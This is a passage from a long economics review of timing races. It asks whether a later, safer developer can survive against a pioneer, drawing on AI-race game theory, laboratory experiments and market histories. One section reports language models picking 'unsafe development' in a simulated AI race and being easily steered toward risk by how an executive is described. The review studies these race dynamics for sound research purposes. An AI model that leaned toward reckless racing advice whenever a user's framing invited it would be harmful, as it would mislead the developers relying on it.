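If an accident ended only the profits of the leader that caused it, the same hazard would favour waiting. With a hazard of 10%, and on the cautious assumption that the follower gains nothing when the leader disappears, the leader would enter at its preferred date of 9.3 years, long before the crossing date of 14.4. The follower would then earn 51% more than the leader. A careful developer's prospects in this example therefore depend heavily on whether a rival's accident harms only the rival or other firms too.

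When development is expensive, the follower keeps its advantage at a higher shared hazard. In the earlier waiting game with a development cost of $2 million a year per unit of quality reached, a shared hazard of 5% a year cuts the follower's profit from $55.5 million to about $25 million and the leader's from $41.6 million to about $22 million, if spending stops after a disaster. Late entry is therefore worth less, but the waiting game turns into a race only when the hazard reaches about 11% a year.

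### A hazard that falls with quality

Assuming a constant hazard leaves out the main reason for being careful, which is that a product developed for longer may be safer. In the case from the table, suppose the hazard is 10% a year if the first product has had less than six years of development and 2% if it has had more.

A firm that launched just before year six would earn at most about $51 million. If both firms wait past year six, they race to enter at year 6.5 and earn $95 million each. Neither therefore has a reason to launch the dangerous product, even if it is sure of being first. The first entry moves from year 3.9 to year 6.5 without any agreement or rule.

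Waiting makes sense for both firms only if the safety improvement is large. If six years of work lowered the hazard only from 10% to 9%, both firms would try to enter at year six, and each would expect to earn about $47 million. Each could earn more by launching slightly before the other, so they would keep moving their launches earlier until they reached year 3.9. Both firms must also know roughly when the safer product will be ready. A firm that believes the danger is exaggerated sees no gain in waiting for it to fall, and its rival has to plan for the possibility that it won't wait.

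### Races with a single winner

Most formal models of AI competition assume there is only one prize, a harsher assumption than the entry models make. The usual starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it with explicit formulas.

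Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. Suppose its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. The other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make winning worth about 0.2. Losing is also worth 0.2, half of the leader's safety level, so the other team has no reason to cut. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the other team would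 overtake it with a safety level of about 0.3, because losing would be worth only 0.25.

Care is thus something only the more capable team can afford, and only in proportion to its lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ that is no greater than e, the average chance of disaster among n teams is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

With μ at 0.5 and an enmity of 1, that is 83% for two teams and 92% for five.

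A late, safer developer cannot survive commercially in this race. Nobody enters second, and a team that chooses more safety than its lead allows loses. The loser's remaining payoff depends on e, the enmity between teams. Bova and colleagues show that teams can lower e by promising in advance that the winner will give away part of an extremely large profit. The promise makes losing less painful, much as an open market does for a follower. If the winner must donate half, and the teams regard the donations as 20% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72.

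In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

### Waiting to learn while the rival is ahead

Unlike the teams in that race, which choose safety once, the two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) can wait and learn. Each state's technical knowledge grows at random, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, a state can keep waiting or use the technology. If it stops waiting, it also chooses between a more capable version and a safer, less capable one that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

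The lagging state waits when the two states are only moderately hostile, or when it is so far behind that cutting corners would hardly help. If hostility is high and the laggard is close enough to have a chance, it gambles on a risky version. In that case, catching up reduces the danger to both states because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

As in the single race, the outcome for a careful developer that is behind depends on how bad it is to live with a victorious rival. Waiting gives it a chance to catch up before the leader acts, but the first successful user still takes the strategic advantage, so a safer version that arrives later wins nothing. This winner-take-all assumption fits a military contest better than a market with monthly subscriptions.

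Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both states keep to the bargain without outside enforcement.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, safer technology does not always reduce the total risk. When a risky version becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have waited or used a less risky version may switch to it. Each further improvement lowers the total risk only when the technology is already safe enough.

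### When the disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, brings the disaster into the comparison between leading and following that drives preemption. Deploying a powerful AI costs I and succeeds safely with probability p. If it succeeds, the AI is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. If it fails, each side loses D. So

leading pays (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

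following pays SpV − (1 − p)D.

The term (1 − p)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a firm compares them. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the value of V at which leading becomes better than following.

Suppose deployment costs 10, ruin costs each firm 100, and the chance of safe deployment is 80%. If deployment is safe, the leader gains V and the follower gets nothing. Leading beats following once V exceeds 12.5, but leading is profitable only when V exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. When V is 25, for example, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each firm would rather deploy at a loss than let its rival deploy. If ruin costs 200 instead, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5.

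The cancellation is exact because any disaster in Tan's model results from a single deployment and harms both firms equally. In the entry model with a constant hazard, the danger builds up during the years the follower is still preparing, so it reduces the expected payoff from following more than the payoff from leading. This is worse for a careful firm than if the two effects cancelled out.

Tan's conclusion that no disaster is large enough to deter the firms is too strong, however. It rests on the assumption that if one firm holds back, the other will deploy. At a value of 25, both would do better if neither deployed, since each would then get zero rather than a loss. If the value stays at 25, holding back together is also an equilibrium, much like the late joint adoption that Fudenberg and Tirole found. This equilibrium breaks down if both firms are sure that the value will pass 37.5.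 Each would then want to deploy first when the value reached that level, and the firms would undercut each other until deployment came forward to a value of 12.5. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, which is an empirical claim that the model does not establish.

A late developer's survival depends on the follower's share, S, which Tan sets close to zero on the assumption that the first general AI will dominate every field. If the follower could count on 40% of the value in the example, the firms would not race until V reached 62.5, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for them jointly. A penalty only for deploying unsafely would also work, because it would lower the leader's payoff and not the follower's. By Tan's formula, the penalty would have to be twice one firm's loss from ruin, which nobody could pay if the ruin were global.

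In this model, a developer worried about disaster has more reason to hurry if it thinks its own methods are safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. Letting the rival go first then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing 100. That is an expected loss of 10, which equals the cost of deploying, so the developer would rather lead than follow at any positive value of V. The rival may likewise believe that its own AI is the safer one.

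### Racing or keeping pace with safety

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together so that safety research could keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would slow down together out of self-interest.

Their two companies are always in the market and never launch or win anything. Each chooses how fast to raise the capability of its technology, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard that may grow with the distance and that would end both companies' profits.

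Until then, each company earns

e^(α · own capability − β · rival's capability), with α greater than β.

If both advance equally, both earn more. Development itself costs nothing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's racing profile, both companies go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, companies that are level stay on the safety threshold as it rises. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses its best response, which may be to stay on the threshold, pause until safety catches up, or race a little further before pausing. If the technology is already far beyond what is safe, the companies keep racing even under this profile, because waiting for safety would take too long.

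The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with the gain from racing. A company that races while its rival's behaviour stays the same raises the growth rate of its profit by (1 − g)α. If both race, each gains only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with a discount rate of 3, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two gains are 1.0 and 0.5. The table gives each company's lifetime value per unit of current profit, assuming a constant hazard above the threshold.

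| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both keep pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.3, pacing cannot last because either company could do better by racing permanently. At a hazard of 1.2, a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both companies to race.

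Between the two cutoffs, both companies prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate a case in which the hazard grows with distance and is equivalent to 0.9. If a company slightly ahead slows down until its rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing, the first company gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but it makes slowing down a mistake unless the rival responds.

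When safety research moves faster, a much smaller danger is enough to hold the companies back. If the threshold rises at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2, because a company that keeps pace with safety then gives up little speed.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose a company's new capability becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create danger, only after a fixed lag. A company that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and keep it once both are racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows pacing only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time, and with a hazard of 0.6 the limit is about 0.09. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, but even full openness won't produce it if the hazard is below the lower one. In the preemption games of Hopenhayn and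 Squintani, secrecy made firms wait longer. Here it makes them rush, because it weakens the threat of a quick response that keeps them slow.

A developer that falls behind always survives in this model, because the profit formula never reaches zero and there are no running costs. In the example, a developer with a gap of 0.1 earns 18% less than it would if level with the leader, and it keeps earning that for as long as the market lasts. A real laboratory has to pay for staff and computers, so the formula cannot show whether it would run out of money.

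The careful developer is the leader, not the follower. Only the most advanced technology creates danger, so the follower adds no risk by catching up and goes at full speed. The leader has to hold back, and it gives up its lead by keeping to the threshold. This reverses the roles in the entry models, because the careful developer has a less capable product than it could have had and does not later gain buyers who prefer that product.

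### Stopping first

Companies in the pacing model can always start again, but an earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), makes stopping permanent. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and the hazard comes from developing technology, not from using it. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

In one example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, the discount rate is 10% a year and the hazard during development is high enough to cause disaster after one year on average. If both firms stop immediately, each gets 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race until disaster, each gets 1.18 times that profit. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74 times that profit, because its own technology stops improving, its rival's keeps improving and the danger continues.

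In this example, if each firm can see immediately when the other has stopped, both stop right away, because a firm that stops knows its rival will then find it best to stop too. If firms learn of a rival's stop only after a delay, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium, but here the average delay must be more than 15 years.

When news that a rival has stopped arrives with a moderate delay, each firm prefers to stop second. The firm that continues a little longer ends up with better technology and loses little if it stops as soon as it learns that the other has. Unlike the second-mover advantage in the entry models, this one rewards the less careful firm. The advantage shrinks as news gets faster, and so does the time that firms waste waiting for each other.

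Suppose instead that each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. The two could still stop together when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years, because so much is at stake. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race to disaster in every equilibrium, since each firm loses little by continuing until it sees proof that the other has stopped. Below about seven months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and hope the other responds. A partial increase in transparency can therefore make the outcome worse.

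The careful firm in *Racing to Ruin* stays in business with a weaker product, provided its rival stops before a disaster happens. This result depends on the assumption that a firm keeps earning from its technology after it stops improving it. If customers quickly abandoned last year's model, β would be large and a firm that stopped alone would soon earn very little.

### A laggard that keeps part of the value

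*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to describing a developer that is both late and safer. In its model, three laboratories are working towards an AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, and each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A slower laboratory arrives later but has more time for safety research at each step, which lowers the danger it adds for everyone.

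If no disaster occurs, every laboratory keeps a stake B, whatever its place. The commercial leader also wins a prize worth 3B. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning it over a given rival by 1.078, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. Being first therefore helps a lot but does not guarantee the prize.

A laboratory that speeds up gets the full benefit of its improved odds but counts only its own share of the added danger. In Gan's baseline, it accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough to justify the extra month.

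| | Time to reach the goal at the usual pace | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One common pace, chosen for joint profit | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an input, not a forecast. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories choose the assumed speed. If the chance of disaster is 25% instead of 75%, the gap between racing and the common pace shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

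Gan also calculates what happens if one laboratory adopts the common pace alone. Its rivals slow down, cutting the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Gan does not report how much the careful laboratory loses, but the next table shows expected payoffs calculated from the paper's formulas, as multiples of B.

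| | Careful laboratory | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One laboratory adopts the common pace alone | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| All three adopt the common pace | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The careful laboratory arrives about four years after its rivals and has a 1% chance of the prize, but its payoff falls by only about a fifth because everyone is more likely to survive and it still has its stake. Its rivals benefit far more, since they also gain from the extra safety and divide the prize between them.

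Suppose one laboratory shows milder restraint, spending 10% of its computing power on capability instead of 50%. It arrives about ten months after the others and keeps a 19% chance of the prize. Its expected payoff is nearly the same as in the race, while the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 68%.

These results depend on B. A laboratory that arrives four years late keeps the whole stake, even though it offers nothing its rivals don't already sell, and it needs no income in the meantime. In the entry models, a late firm might earn something because its product is better, but Gan's model includes no such reason. If the prize were the only value, a laboratory that slowed down alone would have only its 1% chance.

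Spending more on safety does not replace slowing down. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of disaster in the race falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability, leaving none for customers. Publishing every discovery immediately would slow them to the common pace, because no laboratory could get ahead. The careful laboratory would no longer have to choose between safety and its place in the race, but it would have no discoveries of its own to sell.

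## Laboratory experiments on when to move

Experiments in which people play timing games for money support the prediction that rivalry makes people rush, but they offer much less evidence on whether a late player with a better product comes out ahead.

### Racing to be first

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) tested whether people invest sooner when a rival can invest first. According to the 2008 working paper, 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, watched the value of an investment move up and down on a screen. It started at 50 points and tended to rise, but it could vanish at any moment. On average it lasted about half a minute in one version and about a minute in the other. Each student had a private cost of between 50 and 80 points and could invest once per round, earning the value at that moment minus the cost.

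The students played 10 rounds alone, 25 against two randomly chosen rivals, and then 10 more alone. With rivals, only the first to invest earned anything, and nobody learned whether a rival had already invested until the round ended.

In theory, a student with a cost of 60 who plays alone should wait until the value reaches 90 in the first version and 108 in the second. With two rivals, the same student should invest before the value reaches 67 in either version. The median investment came at a value of about 80 and 87 when students played alone, and about 66 or 67 when they had rivals. As predicted, the difference between the two versions mattered only when there were no rivals.

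The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time. When the student with the middle cost won, their cost was usually close to the lowest, with a median difference of 2.5 points.

The students departed from the theory in two ways. Even without rivals, most invested well before the best moment, so competition doesn't fully explain their haste. Teffahi and Hichri note in *The Strategies of New Technology Adoption under Real Options* that people in such experiments often invest too early, although some eventually learn to wait. With rivals, the students should have settled for less profit when their costs were high. Instead, they seem to have aimed for about the same profit whatever their cost, starting at 7 or 8 points and accepting less in later rounds. In simulations, the equilibrium strategy earned less than a cent more per round than the best rule of this kind.

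The student who came second in this game earned nothing, so the students had no reason to follow. The experiment shows that people rush when only the first can win, but it can't show whether a race leaves the leader and the follower with equal profits.

### Waiting for a rival to give way

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 waiting games for *War of Attrition*, in which firms shared an overcrowded market and each did better if its rival left. The less efficient firms tended to leave first and left close to the predicted times. Players behaved similarly whether the experimenters described the stakes as gains or losses.

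This supports the idea that a difference between firms can determine who moves first. But the players were deciding when to leave a market, and waiting did not improve their products.

### Choosing to lead or follow

Identical players find it harder to settle their roles. In *To Commit or Not to Commit*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2002) let pairs of players decide who would lead. In the 1999 version of the paper, 70 students at Humboldt University in Berlin acted as firms selling identical goods. Each student could fix a quantity in the first period, without knowing whether the other was doing the same, or wait and see what the other did. The price fell as total output rose. Partners changed at random every round.

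A leader that produces 12 units earns 72 points, because the follower's best reply is to produce only 6, which earns the follower 36. If both produce 8, each earns 64. The economists Hamilton and Slutsky had predicted that one firm would lead and the other follow.

That outcome occurred in only 24 of 445 markets when the students could choose any quantity from 3 to 15. In a simpler version with three possible quantities, it occurred in 10 of 200 markets, while both firms produced 8 in 90 markets. Since the outcome was about as rare in the simpler version, confusion is unlikely to explain why it was rare.

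Many followers punished leaders. In the simpler version, 17 of the 27 students who saw their rival commit to 12 units produced more than the 6 that would have earned them the most. Producing 8 instead of 6 reduced the follower's earnings by 4 points and the leader's by 24. Followers also became more likely to punish leaders as they gained experience. In the longer sessions, students who committed to 12 earned an average of 33 points, partly because some faced a rival who had also moved early, while those who waited earned 54.

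Huck and colleagues attribute much of this to players' dislike of earning less than their rivals. Managers who answer to shareholders may be less willing than students playing for about $10 to give up profit for that reason. If managers shared this dislike, it could also disrupt a maturation equilibrium, because each firm might wait longer for the follower's higher profit.

### Games in which waiting improves the product

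The experiment closest to a choice between an early weak product and a late strong one comes from research on scientific publishing. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), students at Arizona State University saw a grid of 25 covered tiles and guessed whether more of them were yellow or blue. They could uncover one tile a second. A guess based on the first tile alone would be right 60% of the time if that tile were a random draw, while uncovering all 25 would make the answer certain.

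Students who played without a rival gained 15 cents for each correct guess and lost 15 cents for each wrong one. Others competed against the recorded guesses of an earlier player. A later answer earned nothing if that player had already guessed correctly, but the prize was still available if the earlier guess was wrong.

Competition led students to uncover fewer tiles before guessing and made their guesses less accurate. In another version, they had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made them work faster, so extra effort did not appear to make up for the lost accuracy.

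A slower player in this game can win with a better answer only if the faster player's answer is wrong. Two correct answers can't split the market, as a weak and a strong product can. The rival is also a recording, so it can't respond to a player who waits.

In Teffahi and Hichri's one-player game, the player chooses two of four projects. Three of the projects use new technologies that appear one after another, each earning more than the last for the same cost. In their two-player game, the players decide whether to invest or wait while the technology's revenue changes at random, but there is no series of improving technologies.

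The maturation equilibrium therefore appears to be untested in the laboratory. In a test, both players would need to earn money after the second entry, and the follower's product would need to improve while the follower waited. The reward for following would also have to be large enough for players to notice. The 1.4% advantage in the original broad-market example would be too small for most people, but in the waiting game with expensive development the follower earns a third more than the leader. An experimenter could then see whether one player leads at its preferred date or both wait to be second.

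### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on a game based on formal models of AI races. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

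Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff. If both players chose it, each earned 2 units that round, compared with 1 each if both chose safe development. If only one chose it, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, there was a 20% chance after each round that the race would end, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe.

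The table compares people's choices after the first round with what two players would expect to earn if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Each player's earnings if both are always safe | Each player's earnings if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose unsafe development earn about an eighth of what two safe players earn. People still chose it more than half the time. One reason may be that a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race, that move raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to 99, even in the riskiest group.

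Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups were almost equally safe. They added the 10% group later, and its members were less safe on average. That group also differed in other ways, including nationality: about 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe choices is not statistically significant in the regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Attitude to risk, which the experimenters measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict behaviour.

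Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for these predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. If a player had just chosen safe development, seeing the rival choose unsafe development raised the player's odds of an unsafe move in the next round by more than 80%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe moves, each step behind was associated with an increase in the odds of an unsafe move of about a third in one version of the full analysis and about a quarter in the other. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, and only just. When a player had just made an unsafe move, the estimated relationship reversed, and players further ahead were more likely to make another. These estimates also show only associations, because a player's position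 depends on earlier choices. The experiment gives only tentative support to the theoretical prediction that a developer will gamble when slightly behind.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%.

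The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The next table compares their rates of unsafe choices over the whole race with people's rates from the second round on.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
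| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |

Claude Opus 5 had the sharpest response, choosing unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds of 340 people and 420 model players into 11 common patterns, leaving out about 13% that fitted none of them. People used all 11 patterns, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns. A model can therefore match the average person without reproducing the variation among people.

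The models were also easy to steer. Pham and colleagues told some of them how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A model might give a developer very different advice about whether to race depending on how the developer described itself.

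It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model outside that group. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the effect of a new move only 22% of the time. The seven models may have done better, but we can't tell that from their choices alone.

### A race with no late entry

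Neither people nor models could skip the race and enter later with a better product. Safe development reduced the risk of a setback, but it did not give the player a better product. The loser kept only the small payments from each round.

If one player is always safe and the other always unsafe in a nine-round race, the safe player earns 5.4 units. The unsafe player earns an average of 109 units when the maximum risk is 10% and 12 when it is 90%, so it does better on average than the safe player even when it is very likely to ruin itself.

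This happens because nobody gets the prize if the winner has a setback. If it went to the other player instead, then at a maximum risk of 90% the safe player would expect 95 units and the unsafe player 12. At 60%, they would expect 65 and 49. The unsafe player would still come out ahead only at 10%. Fernández Domingos and Han used the same prize rule in every group, so they didn't test whether people would be more careful if a rival's accident left the market open to them.

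## Market records of pioneers and later entrants

Unlike the laboratory experiments, market histories cover products that stay on sale for decades and firms that arrive late with a better product. The first firm to sell a new kind of product has rarely led its market in the long run. It is much harder to establish how often late entrants succeed, because most of those that failed left little trace.

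### How surveys overstated the pioneers' success

Until the early 1990s, most evidence favoured going first. Much of it came from PIMS, a database of surveys of existing businesses. In several PIMS studies, market shares averaged about 30% for pioneers, 19% for early followers and 13% for late entrants, according to Tellis and Golder's *First to Market, First to Fail* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1996).

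A survey of existing businesses leaves out the pioneers that failed. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, looked for them in articles and books, most written while the markets were still developing. They identified the first firm to sell in each of 36 product categories, from sewing machines to video games, and checked what had become of its brand by 1990.

Of the 36 pioneers, 17 had failed, meaning the original brand was no longer on sale in its category. The average market share was 10% across all 36, counting failures as zero, and 19% among the 19 survivors. Leaving out the failures therefore accounts for nearly half of the difference between the 10% average and the 30% in the surveys.

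Most of the rest probably comes from firms that wrongly described themselves as pioneers. PIMS asked each business whether it was "one of the pioneers", and 52% said yes. Employees of a successful company may believe this if nobody remembers the company that came before it. For example, one influential study listed Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

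Golder and Tellis tested this explanation by looking at early leaders, the firms with the largest share when sales first began to grow quickly.

| | Average market share | Failed | Still the market leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described pioneers in PIMS | About 30% | Not counted | Almost half |
| True pioneers | 10% | 47% | 11% |
| True pioneers that survived | 19% | – | 21% |
| Early leaders | 28% | 8% | 53% |

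The early leaders look much like the "pioneers" in the surveys, but they entered an average of 13 years after the true pioneers. In categories that began after the Second World War, the gap was five years.

A well-known list of lasting brands is misleading for the same reason. It shows that 19 of the 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 still led in 1983. Golder and Tellis traced the origins of 12 of these markets and found that only one of the lasting leaders, Crisco shortening, had been first in its market.

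Pioneers in the post-war categories typically led for only five years, often while few people were buying. In the entry models, by contrast, the market is at full size from the day the leader enters. If sales start slowly, a pioneer gains less from its years without competitors than it does in those models, and a late firm gives up less by waiting.

Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object to how Golder and Tellis drew the boundaries between markets. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, nine years behind 3M's Thermofax, while Lieberman and Montgomery regard it as the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis reply that if categories are narrow enough, every leader counts as the pioneer of its own category. The dispute affects how many pioneers count as failures, but both sides' accounts are consistent with Xerox arriving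 after other copiers and winning with a better one.

### The late entrants that failed

The early leaders' 8% failure rate understates the risk of entering late, because Golder and Tellis selected these firms for having become leaders, which leaves out late entrants that never did well. About 30 companies were making copying machines when Xerox brought out its plain-paper copier in 1959, and most of them are now forgotten.

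Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 categories, or about ten per category. If every brand had been equally likely to end up as the leader, pioneers would have led in about 10% of categories, and they led in 11%. By this rough measure, pioneers did no worse than the typical later brand, and they lost the lead so often because they had many rivals. If the histories missed many late brands that failed, pioneers did better than average.

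Researchers can use the Thomas Register, a national buying guide to American manufacturers, to track early followers that failed as well as those that succeeded. In a sample of 167 new markets for industrial goods, 66% of pioneers were still listed ten years after they entered, compared with 48% of the 267 early followers. These followers usually entered about three years after the pioneer.

Much of the pioneers' advantage came from the years before they had a competitor. When ten-year survival is measured from the first follower's arrival, the difference falls from 18 percentage points to 7, a gap that could be due to chance. Followers' chances improved with a short delay but fell with a longer one. The sample includes only markets that lasted at least ten years, so it leaves out pioneers whose markets disappeared sooner.

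These figures are consistent with the high failure rate Golder and Tellis found, since a brand has more time to fail over a century than over ten years. But they show that firms can't assume entering second is safer.

### Where quality matters most

None of these counts measures whether the later product was better. Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002), in *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, estimated for 36 product categories how much a later entrant gained from newer technology, through higher quality or lower costs. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in categories where this gain was large.

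For 12 of the categories, they also measured how much buyers cared about quality and variety. Pioneers did worse in categories where buyers cared more about quality, and better where buyers cared more about variety. This fits the theory, since a better product can win over any buyer who cares mainly about quality, while a pioneer can keep the buyers whose tastes it suits. Golder worked on both studies, each covering 36 categories, so they probably share much of their data.

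Similarly, in the earlier results, 67% of pioneers failed in durable goods, such as dishwashers and cameras, compared with 28% in goods that people buy repeatedly, such as chewing gum. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods.

Where products hardly differ, the advantage of being first can last longer. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of American money market funds, which are easy to copy. The first fund of a given kind had an average market share of 29%, the second 19% and the third 6%.

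A later entrant with a better product may still fail to overtake the leader. In *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, Poletti, Engelland and Ling describe the case of VisiCalc, the first easy-to-use spreadsheet program, which went on sale in May 1979. Computer makers supplied it with their machines, which gave it a strong hold on distribution. SuperCalc followed after nine months and Microsoft's Multiplan after 30. Both were superior, but neither displaced VisiCalc.

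Lotus 1-2-3 was released in January 1983 and succeeded. It combined a spreadsheet with graphics and a database, and Lotus advertised it on television, so customers began asking computer makers for it. Lotus later bought the developer of VisiCalc, an earlier spreadsheet, and withdrew that program. Microsoft then overtook Lotus with Excel, which did much the same things but benefited from Microsoft's control of Windows and from working well with the company's other programs.

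Someone who simply counted late entrants in the spreadsheet market would record two successes, Lotus and Excel. They would probably miss SuperCalc and Multiplan, and they would credit Excel's success to quality when much of it came from Windows.

A better product can be a less ambitious one, as handheld computers show. Apple's Newton, launched in 1993 at $699, became notorious for misreading its owners' handwriting. Palm's Pilot arrived three years later at $299. Its users wrote in a simplified alphabet that it could read reliably, and it sold far better. Palm's founder had also worked on the Zoomer, another handheld that failed in 1993, so the company had learned from its own early product as well as from Apple's.

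### Late entrants in two drug markets

In *Late Mover Advantage*, Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) give the most detailed comparison of late entrants with better products and those that were merely late. They tracked monthly prescriptions of 13 brands in two American drug markets during the 1970s and 1980s. To find out which drugs were better, they asked 32 doctors to rate each one on dosage, effectiveness, side effects and the range of conditions it could treat.

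In each market, the doctors rated the second drug to arrive clearly above the first. They rated none of the nine later drugs better than the first.

| | First drug | Better late drug | Other late drugs (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Market 1** | | | |
| Months after the first drug | – | 71 | 112 to 139 |
| Prescriptions in the final month | 988,000 | 1,722,000 | 227,000 |
| Average monthly marketing | $1.2 million | $2.2 million | $1.6 million |
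| **Market 2** | | | |
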